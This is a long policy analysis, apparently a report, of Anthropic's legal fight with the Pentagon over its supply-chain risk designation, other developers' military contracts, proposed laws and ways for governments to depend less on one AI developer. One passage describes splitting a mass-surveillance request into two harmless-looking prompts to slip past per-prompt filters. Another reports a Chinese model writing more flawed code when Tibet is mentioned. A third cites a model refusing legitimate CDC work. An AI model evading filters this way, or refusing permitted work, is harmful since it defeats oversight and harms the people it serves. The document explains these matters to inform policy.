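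On 26 March Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction against Trump's and Hegseth's orders and one of the two legal designations. She left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers. Twelve days later Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme that uses its new Mythos model to find and fix weaknesses in important software. The company had already briefed senior officials from several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. Around the same time, according to news reports that Lin cited, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use the model, and the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it.

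The injunction explains how a civilian agency like NASA could use Mythos. The National Security Agency's use is harder to explain, because the agency is part of the Pentagon and the March order covered all Pentagon systems. The government gave Lin no evidence to explain the collaboration. One possible explanation is that finding software flaws requires less trust than choosing targets, since an engineer can check each flaw before acting on it, though the order did not make that distinction.

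### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth based the designation on two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code comes from a 2010 law to protect the Pentagon's most sensitive systems from tampering. Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers information technology across federal agencies. Congress allows only the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review decisions under section 4713. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in that court and one in California for its other claims.

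| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon by 2 to 1 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotaging a system, maliciously adding a function, or otherwise "subverting" it | Sabotaging a product, maliciously adding a function, extracting data, or otherwise "manipulating" it |
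| Evidence | No concrete basis for expecting sabotage | Claude's built-in restrictions and the dispute over a military operation were enough |
| Procedure | The Pentagon skipped required steps, and this may have affected the outcome | Any lack of early notice did no harm, because Anthropic had a hearing later |
| Free speech | The government punished public criticism | The Pentagon acted on the refusal of a contract term |
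| Remedy | Designation set aside, with a permanent injunction | Exclusion remains in force |

The difference in wording explains much of the split. Lin found that section 3252 was aimed at covert acts and hacking, and an American company that openly demands a contract term is hard to describe as an adversary intent on subversion. Congress used broader wording in the 2018 law. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

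### What "manipulate" means

The D.C. Circuit's decision depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, took the word to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and took "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse a task, and denies the military a function when the model refuses. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

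Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so covers only intentional subversion by deceptive means. In her reading, it does not cover a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. She did not reach the First Amendment claim because she concluded that the law did not authorise the exclusion, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

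The text gives the majority some support, because Congress replaced "an adversary" with "any person" and attached "maliciously" to only one of the listed acts. But the majority's definition is broad, because almost every commercial software company restricts what its product can do, and many enforce those restrictions in the code. Henderson warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. CCIA makes a similar criticism, but it is a trade association for technology companies and had backed Anthropic in the case.

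### The same evidence, read differently

The two definitions don't account for all of the courts' disagreement. Lin stressed that the Pentagon tests every version of Claude and decides whether to install it. She reasoned that there was no emergency, because officials could decline a future version if it might be flawed. The D.C. Circuit replied that the Pentagon needs new versions, since it cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each of them.

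The D.C. Circuit's point about updates is reasonable, but its evidence about refusals is weaker. The judges wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The best-documented case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the commercial model, not Claude Gov. That case proves that training can block a government user's work, but not that Anthropic would use training to obstruct a military operation.

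In May, the judges in the majority had worried about unpredictability in general. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas said Claude might not work as the government wanted, and that Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The government conceded in California that other models share this problem.

Both laws also required Hegseth to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, but government lawyers said this would not keep it out of subcontractors' work. Lin answered that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memo and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies. She found only standard phrases about alternatives in the government's file, and no discussion of them in six identical letters to congressional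 committees. The D.C. Circuit held that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining every contractor's use of Claude. That reasoning is more convincing for systems used in combat than for a contractor's office software, yet the order treated them alike.

### Notice and free speech

Section 4713 normally requires a warning and a chance to respond before an exclusion, but in an urgent case the Pentagon may provide them afterwards. It sent its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June. The D.C. Circuit held that this was enough, and that Anthropic could no longer claim that the lack of warning had harmed it, because it had already made its case and lost. Critics can point out that Hegseth had publicly called his decision "final" before anyone had written the supporting memo, so he was unlikely to change his mind.

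Lin found no urgency. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Anthropic raised a related contradiction in the D.C. case, which was that the Pentagon wanted the company to keep providing Claude for up to six months while barring other contractors from using it. The military had a practical reason, since it could not replace Claude overnight in wartime, but it was still willing to keep using Claude in the operations where sabotage would do the most harm.

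Lin also criticised the choice of Michael to write the risk assessment. Pentagon regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to write it, but Michael wrote it, and did so while he was negotiating the contract. He said a reorganisation had given his office the job, but the Pentagon had not changed the regulation.

The sharpest disagreement was over free speech. The D.C. Circuit relied on the sequence of events. The Pentagon signed the July 2025 agreement even though Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and it kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay. It acted only when Anthropic rejected the clause. The three judges, including Henderson, had already written in April that the refusal prompted the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

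Lin used a different test. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions, the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech. She found that the government had not proved this. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology, and Michael had listed its press statements among the reasons it posed a risk. Government lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed, in which case accepting the clause would not have removed the danger.

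The D.C. Circuit's chronology is good evidence against the claim that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for its general views on AI. It is less useful for judging whether the Pentagon punished the company for making this dispute public. Amodei rejected the clause and published his explanation on the same day, 26 February, so the timing is consistent with either a response to the rejection or punishment for the publicity.

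The courts were also judging different acts. Lin was reviewing the government-wide ban and the boycott of Anthropic by military suppliers, which are much harder to explain as contract decisions. The Pentagon's objection to Anthropic's terms for autonomous weapons gave the Treasury no reason to stop using Claude. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain.

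### Where the cases stand

Lin's ruling allows civilian agencies to use Claude again and lets military suppliers use it in unrelated business, but it does not oblige anyone to buy it. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon refuse to deal with Anthropic and bar contractors from using its products in military work. Some contractors may stop using those products entirely. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers from the firm Blank Rome suggest that they consider whether to do so.

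The commercial harm is hard to measure. Anthropic told Lin that the measures, if fully enforced, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers had contacted it with concerns, and one partner had switched to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Government lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had already suspended most of the measures by then. But the designation under section 4713 was in force throughout. In April the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend it, calling the danger a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

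On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would take the case. Morse bases the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favouring the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but the other judges could use the argument in Henderson's dissent.

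In April, the government separately appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. The Ninth Circuit appeal was still open in October (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the D.C. case as ongoing in mid-November, and its summary mentions no settlement.

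## Who should decide what a model may be used for

The rulings in Anthropic's case will affect how hard a developer can bargain with the Pentagon, but they don't settle which military uses of AI are acceptable. The Pentagon thinks elected officials should decide that. Anthropic thinks a seller may attach conditions, and some members of Congress want to write the rules themselves. Whoever decides also needs a way to enforce the decision, and the available ways depend on the kind of limit and on whose computers run the model.

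### Ways of limiting a model

| Method | Who can enforce it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A usage policy | The developer, by objecting or ending the service | The developer may never learn of a breach on a classified network |
| A contract clause | Either side, by complaining, terminating or going to court | The wording is vague, the evidence is secret or the contract expires |
| Training the model to refuse | Nobody has to, because the model responds to each prompt as it arrives | Users reword the request, or the model refuses legitimate work |
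| Filters, which are separate programs that check prompts and answers | Whoever runs them | The operator loosens them, or a disguised request gets through |
| Restrictions on where the model runs | Whoever controls the weights and the computers | A model in a distant data centre can still send instructions to a weapon |
| Company staff on site | The staff, by objecting or telling their managers | They see only some of the work, and secrecy rules limit whom they can tell |

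Suppose an analyst has the location records of ten million phones, bought from a data broker, and asks a model which phones were at a protest and where their owners sleep. A usage policy may forbid this request but can't prevent the analyst from making it. A model trained to refuse mass surveillance might decline, and a filter might block the prompt and alert someone. The analyst could instead split the request into two prompts, one asking for every device inside a rectangle on a map on Saturday afternoon and the other asking where each of those devices spends most nights. Neither prompt mentions a protest, so a filter that checks one prompt at a time would probably miss the surveillance, though a person who followed the whole project would probably notice it.

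On the Pentagon's classified networks, Anthropic could not see or block prompts, so it relied on its usage policy and Claude's training. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can do much more to enforce limits on use. But the better a developer can enforce those limits, the more its control resembles the "operational veto" that the Pentagon objected to.

The president has since made that objection government policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, including subcontractors. They can grant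 exceptions of up to a year each.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its agreement for classified work on 28 February 2026. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) includes some of the contract's wording, and OpenAI added more on 2 March. The page mixes contract text with the company's explanation of what the contract achieves, which differs from the text in important ways.

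| Subject | Published contract text | OpenAI's description |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes", consistent with operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols | More guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's |
| Autonomous weapons | The system will not independently direct them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | The system cannot power them, because it runs only in the cloud |
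| Surveillance, February text | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with the laws listed | Mass domestic surveillance is a red line |
| Surveillance, March addition | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data | Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement |
| Changes in the law | One Pentagon directive cited by date, other laws without one | Today's standards keep applying even if laws or policies change |
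| Enforcement | Nothing in the published passages | OpenAI runs its own filters, has cleared staff involved and can terminate after a breach |

The published text commits the Pentagon. OpenAI's description may rest on clauses it hasn't released, but nobody outside can check that.

The weapons clause is narrower than OpenAI's stated red line, which is that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The clause applies only where another rule already requires human control. The main such rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) notes that this phrase has never had a clear definition. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike, so the clause may not apply to some autonomous weapons.

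OpenAI's technical argument is better. A drone that has to keep fighting while the enemy jams its radio needs a model on board, and OpenAI says it is not supplying models for that. But a weapon with a working connection could receive its targets from a model in a data centre. Other cases are less clear. Toh and Ayoub describe a $100 million Pentagon contest, launched in January 2026, for technology that directs swarms of drones on a commander's orders. One successful team, led by the software company Applied Intuition, plans to use an OpenAI model to turn spoken commands into machine-readable instructions. The model would translate orders rather than choose targets, but a mistranslation could send the drones to the wrong place.

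The March addition on surveillance improves on the February wording, which ruled out only "unconstrained" monitoring and so suggested that monitoring with some constraints was acceptable. The new wording specifically covers data that the government buys, which was one of Amodei's main worries. But it still forbids only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking. An agency that searched millions of phone records for foreign spies, and learned a great deal about Americans in the process, could say that it had done neither.

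OpenAI's claim that the contract preserves today's rules is harder to judge. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) examined this in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* on the day of the amendment. The published text cites the directive's version of 25 January 2023 in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. The Pentagon could therefore argue that it means whatever policy is in force at the time. This became a practical question in June, when the president's memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive.

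The same memorandum is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise to keep "full discretion" over its filters and update them as it sees fit. A filter that blocks a military user's prompt prevents use of the system, at least for that task. The filters may be compatible with the memorandum if the government approves each one in advance, but then OpenAI would no longer have full discretion.

### Google, xAI and the others

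Google amended an existing Pentagon contract in late April 2026 to put its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose." The contract is classified, and most of what the public knows about it comes from an unnamed source cited by the news site The Information. According to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, that source said the two sides agreed not to use Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control." As worded, the condition could apply to both uses, which would allow domestic mass surveillance with appropriate oversight.

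The deal also gives Google no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it decides on its own. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticised the deal as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". A Google spokesperson called the deal a responsible way to support national security, with industry-standard terms. In a letter published hours before the news broke, more than 560 employees had asked Pichai to refuse such an arrangement, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*.

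Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* cites a Bloomberg report that Google withdrew from the military drone swarm contest in February after an internal ethics review. Google could refuse to build that product, but under the reported terms of the April deal, it can't object if the Pentagon uses Gemini for something similar.

Very little is public about xAI's terms, so we can't tell whether it asked for any exceptions. Fortune (2026) reports that xAI, OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all accepted language similar to Google's, and that only Anthropic refused. OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every developer. But if Google's terms are looser, as reported, officials can move sensitive work to the supplier with the fewest conditions, and one developer's contract can do little to prevent a use that another developer permits.

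### How much "lawful" settles

All of these agreements depend on the word "lawful". This is enough for many military tasks. For example, the law of war forbids deliberate attacks on civilians no matter who plans them, so developers don't need a special clause against them. The word is much less helpful for bulk data and autonomous weapons, the two subjects of Anthropic's limits.

In 2018 the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to get a week of someone's location records from a phone company. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the ruling covered data it bought. Toh and Ayoub confirm that the agency has bought smartphone location data, and they argue that analysing Americans' personal data on a large scale conflicts with the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. In 2024 the House of Representatives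 passed a bill to stop agencies buying data they would otherwise need a warrant for, but the Senate never voted on it.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to Newswav's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill*. Mass surveillance is illegal if the term means tapping everyone's phone without a warrant. If it includes feeding purchased records to a model, the Pentagon's own lawyers have taken the view that much of it is legal. The two sides could therefore agree that mass surveillance is wrong and still disagree about nearly every real case.

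No US statute bans autonomous weapons. The law of war judges whether an attack distinguishes fighters from civilians and avoids excessive harm, so a sufficiently accurate machine could comply with it. Most of the other limits come from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which the defence secretary can rewrite. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) adds that people can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

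Two bills before the Senate in 2026 show how much depends on the definition of an autonomous weapon. S. 4656 treats a weapon as autonomous if it can "select and engage" targets by itself after someone has switched it on. S. 4697 requires only that it can "identify, select, or engage" them. Since the 1950s, armed forces have used missiles that home in on an aircraft chosen by the pilot. Such a missile might count as autonomous under S. 4697, because it engages the target unaided, but it would not under S. 4656, because the pilot selected the target.

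A contract clause that allows all lawful uses leaves the hardest questions to whoever interprets the law. For a secret programme, that usually means lawyers in the executive branch.

### Leaving the decision to elected officials

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, sets out the view of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Thayer writes that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations." Like Michael, Thayer bases this on accountability to voters. The institute also argued in court that a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

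This argument also has a practical side. If five developers each have their own list of forbidden uses, an officer has to know which model is answering before knowing what it will do. Suppliers' judgements can also affect wars, as in 2022, when Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Musk may have been right to fear escalation, but a company executive was deciding how a war would be fought.

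Critics answer that voters can't hold anyone responsible for a use of AI they never hear about. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the autonomous weapons directive, makes a related point in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of essays by Nguyen and Horowitz. He approves of the memorandum's emphasis on human responsibility and thinks it continues much of Biden's policy. But such a system works only if the people enforcing it respect checks and balances, and he doubts that many people trust this White House to do so. EPIC, a privacy group, says more bluntly in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

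Defenders can reply that secret work can still be overseen. Congressional committees and inspectors general can examine classified programmes, and a commander who breaks the law can face a court martial. A developer's policy team faces nothing comparable. This reply is good when officials tell the committees what they are doing, but weaker when the legal interpretation itself is secret, because the committees may not know what to ask.

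Thayer's position also requires that a company be able to decline in practice. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and the government responded with a designation, a government-wide ban and a call for contractors to boycott the company. The institute can defend the designation on the grounds that Claude might otherwise reach the military inside a contractor's product, but that reason doesn't justify the boycott. If a company loses its civilian customers for refusing one clause, its right to decline means little.

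### Letting the seller set conditions

Commercial software almost always comes with conditions, and federal buying rules have long told agencies to accept customary software licences that are legal and meet the government's needs. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four trade associations told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon had treated a disagreement over commercial terms as a supply chain risk. They warned that technology companies would reconsider whether government work was worth the risk. Many of their members sell to the government or use Claude in their products, so the associations had an interest in the result.

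The argument is strongest when the seller knows about a defect. If a manufacturer says its helicopter isn't safe above a certain altitude, nobody accuses the company of usurping the president's authority. Amodei made this kind of argument against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons, calling some uses "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do."

Civil liberties groups also make a constitutional argument. In a June brief to Judge Lin, FIRE (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the libertarian Cato Institute and two other groups argued that Anthropic's decisions about what Claude will say, analyse or refuse are expression. The groups said people at the company made those choices to reflect their values and their judgements about safety, so the government may not punish the company to make it change them. This seems right for a chatbot that discusses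 politics, but less persuasive for a model that labels objects in a satellite image, where refusing a task looks more like a feature of a machine than a statement of opinion. Even if the groups are right, the First Amendment wouldn't require the Pentagon to buy the product.

The most serious objection is that expertise covers only some of the conditions a company might want. Engineers at Anthropic know how often Claude misidentifies things, but they have no special knowledge of how much privacy Americans should give up for security. Claude's reliability makes little difference to that question, and a more accurate model would make surveillance worse. Companies also change their minds. In 2024 OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses, and in 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build weapons, and citizens who relied on either promise had no way to enforce it.

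Supporters can answer that a condition in a signed contract isn't a veto. The Pentagon knew about Anthropic's limits when it signed, had its own lawyers and could have declined. A limit agreed in advance also differs from an executive deciding in the middle of an operation, as Musk did. But not every condition should be treated alike. The Pentagon can test a documented failure rate for itself, and if it disagrees after testing, it has a reason to override the warning. For surveillance, the company's best argument is that nobody else has set a clear rule, which will no longer apply once somebody does.

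### Writing the limits into law

Contracts expire, and presidents replace each other's policies, as the June memorandum did when it rescinded the Biden administration's equivalent. A statute lasts until Congress changes it. If Congress made a use illegal, every all-lawful-uses clause would exclude it, whether the supplier was Anthropic, Google or xAI. The ban would also cover an open-weight model whose developer has no contract with the Pentagon.

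Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, writes in the essays with Horowitz that Congress should have the power to set these limits. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat from Michigan, told Pentagon officials at a hearing that they had "really no law" to guide them, and that this was Congress's fault.

Senator Slotkin introduced one of the first bills in March 2026. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) describes a bill that would ban using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons or to conduct domestic mass surveillance, and would require humans to authorise lethal strikes by autonomous weapons. In June Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed similar limits, which would also have kept AI out of nuclear targeting. Senators Adam Schiff and Mark Kelly also had bills.

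Most of this activity ended up in the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress has to pass each year. The version that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June drew mainly on a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Liang lists its main requirements:

- People must be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene, and take manual control.
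- The system must keep records of how it selected targets.
- The Pentagon's testing office must check that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.
- The Pentagon must keep a record of failures and near misses.
- Nobody may use AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

In *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (Office of Senator Slotkin, 2026), Slotkin said the committee had included the AI Guardrails Act. That is only partly reassuring, because Liang found the committee's text less specific about surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. On weapons, the text repeats the undefined phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", though the list above gives it some content. The testing office would also get important new work just as the Pentagon was asking to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

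Small Wars Journal reports that a provision from Kelly would write Directive 3000.09 into law, which would limit the rewrite the president had ordered. The Senate committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9, with Kelly voting against it for other reasons, including its size. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, directing it to update its own policy on autonomous systems. ARI's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* criticizes that version for doing nothing to strengthen human control.

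ARI, an advocacy group, has also proposed a "five-second rule" to give a human operator time to think before an AI weapon fires. The rule is more specific than the vague phrase it replaces, but five seconds is short. Sankar claims that one person can now plan 1,000 strikes in four hours. That is 14.4 seconds per strike, nearly three times ARI's minimum, and few people would call it careful deliberation.

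Emil Michael opposed Gillibrand's bill. A critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft said it was misleading to suggest that the bill would "prohibit" the military's use of AI. The opposition reflects a reasonable worry that Congress might define a technology badly and leave the armed forces with that definition for years. The missile example shows how easily that could happen. However, Congress revises the defence bill every year, so it could correct a mistake faster than it can in most laws. It can also set the principle, such as who must authorise a strike, and leave the technical standards to the Pentagon.

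Enforcement is a harder problem. People who suspect the government of spying on them often can't sue, because they can't prove that it happened. Horowitz notes concerns that parts of the administration might not feel bound by rules from Congress. A statute would still give an officer firmer grounds for refusing an order than a supplier's contract does, and Congress can withhold money from a programme that breaks the law. The records and incident reports in the Senate text would help overseers learn about failures and act on them.

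Legislation is the best answer for surveillance, because the disagreement there is about rights and existing law is out of date. But legislation can't settle whether a particular version of Claude or Gemini is accurate enough for a particular weapon. Congress can require tests, but someone with technical knowledge has to run them and say when the model fails.

The House passed its bill on 22 July. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on the two chambers' versions. The committee's announcement doesn't mention AI, and the negotiated text may differ from what each side proposed in the June drafts. Both houses must pass the text and the president must sign it before any of these limits become law.

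## How a government can depend less on a developer

Governments have several ways to protect themselves if a developer raises its price, slows its research or refuses to sell. A law can forbid a military use of AI, but it can't give the Pentagon a model in these cases. Most of the protections secure access to a model, while fewer help officials understand it or keep a unit working when it loses the model it is used to.

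| Option | Dependence it mainly reduces | Main cost | Where governments have tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better contracts | Supply | Weaker protection against bad deals | NASA, the Pentagon |
| Several developers | Supply, and operations if staff practise switching | Repeated testing | The Pentagon |
| Open-weight models | Supply | Chips, engineers and usually an older or weaker model | The Pentagon, with Nvidia's Nemotron |
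| Compulsion | Supply | Lawsuits and an unwilling supplier | Metals in the Korean War, medical supplies in the pandemic |
| National laboratories | Knowledge | Scarce staff and, at the frontier, billions of dollars a year | The Genesis Mission, with company partners |
| A public stake | Little, unless it carries special rights | The share price | Intel, the mining company MP Materials |
| A public-private project | Knowledge and supply | Possibly hundreds of billions of dollars | Nowhere yet for frontier AI |

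### Better contracts

Bowne thinks the Pentagon should become a customer that AI companies compete for, and sets out how in a decision tree of twelve choices. The most important choice is the legal form of the contract, and Bowne prefers other transaction agreements. The contracting office should then describe a problem instead of issuing a specification, and advertise it where software companies will see it, because firms that have never sold to the Pentagon don't read the federal notice site. The office should also narrow the field in stages. The Defense Innovation Unit, for example, starts with a short paper or presentation, then hears a pitch, and asks only the companies still under consideration for a full proposal.

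Ordinary contracts leave much less room to bargain. Even a contract for a commercial product has nearly sixty clauses that the company can't negotiate, and other contracts have more than a hundred. Under the standard rules, intellectual property rights depend on whether the government or the company paid to develop the technology, which is hard to determine for a model that a company trained with its own money and then adapted with military data.

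Bowne also wants Congress to loosen the rules on other transaction agreements. Only companies that took part in a prototype can get the production agreement that follows it. If a university or government laboratory builds the prototype, the firm that could produce it at scale has to go through ordinary procurement. Contract officers also need training. Companies told Bowne that many offices copied the old clauses into the new agreements.

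The Pentagon's acquisition school warns that without the usual rules, the government takes on more risk and needs experienced negotiators. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, says the agreements remove protections against fraud and waste. Bowne replies that federal auditors can still inspect the agreements and that the law on procurement integrity still applies. This is a good answer to the watchdog's claim that there was no oversight at all, but it doesn't address the school's concern that an inexperienced official drafting an agreement from scratch may get a bad deal.

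More flexible contracts would probably attract more bidders, but they wouldn't have prevented the dispute with Anthropic, whose July 2025 agreement was already flexible. The Pentagon could use that flexibility to negotiate protections such as the right to keep running a model for two years after parting with its supplier, six months' notice before a supplier leaves, and help switching to a replacement. Anthropic offered such help voluntarily, but another company might not.

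A government that is a good customer can also become dependent on a company it helps to grow. Bowne presents NASA as a model because it has had broad freedom over its agreements since 1958 and used that freedom to help SpaceX grow. NASA now relies heavily on SpaceX.

### Several developers, with replacements tested in advance

NASA tried to avoid relying on one company by hiring both Boeing and SpaceX in 2014 to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing's capsule developed faults on its first crewed flight in 2024, and its two astronauts came home in SpaceX's Dragon capsule. During a quarrel with President Trump in June 2025, Elon Musk threatened to retire Dragon. He backed down within hours, but NASA had no other American spacecraft that could do the job, despite its contract with Boeing.

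The Pentagon is better placed with language models, since OpenAI, Google and xAI all have working products on its networks. To switch quickly, though, a unit has to know how well a second model does the unit's work. Staff could keep a set of real tasks with known answers, send a small share of each day's work to the second model, and occasionally switch the first model off for a day.

The imaginary command from earlier has 40 workflows, and a team needs three weeks to retest each one. If staff spent two days on each workflow every three months to keep a second model ready, that would take 40 × 2 × 4 = 320 team-days a year, or between one and two teams working full time. That's a lot of work for a precaution, but most of the 120 team-weeks of retesting would already be done when a supplier left. A sensible command would do this only for the workflows it can't operate without.

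Having several developers protects the Pentagon when one of them refuses a contract term. It helps less if they all make the same decision, such as adopting the common limits on development that the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed. Many of the developers also use Nvidia's chips and the same few cloud companies, and on Maven they all depend on Palantir's software.

### Open-weight models

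A government that downloads an open-weight model can keep using it whatever the developer later decides. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that open weights therefore give a state more control than any other arrangement. The developer's staff also don't need security clearances.

*Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a range of "open" models, from fully open-source models, which come with their code and training data, to open-weight models. With either kind, a government has to buy the chips, hire the engineers and accept a weaker model. Epoch AI found that open models trail the frontier by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, which conflicts with Grogan's claim that they have reached it. A model that far behind is good enough to summarise supply reports, but it may not be good enough to defend a network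 against an enemy with a newer one.

The best open-weight models are Chinese, which is awkward for the United States. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China spent seven months examining why American companies use these models. They concluded in November 2026 that the models are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American ones, and that no American open-weight model matches them on price and performance.

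The committees looked closely at Airbnb, the delivery firm DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers anything, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely American firms use these models.

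DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model it had built into a larger system, about as long as the Pentagon gave itself to remove Claude. Owning a copy of a model's weights doesn't make the model easier to replace.

The committees compare the models to the Chinese company Huawei's equipment, which small American phone carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove such equipment. A model is harder to trace than a radio on a tower, because a company can adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. The comparison is weaker for spying, because Airbnb's servers are in the United States. The committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending user data straight to China.

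The remaining danger is how the model behaves. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, wrote code with serious flaws in 19 per cent of tests. The figure rose to 27 per cent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike didn't think the increase was necessarily deliberate, since it could be a side effect of training the model to follow the Communist Party's line. A buyer who tested the model without mentioning Tibet would have missed the increase.

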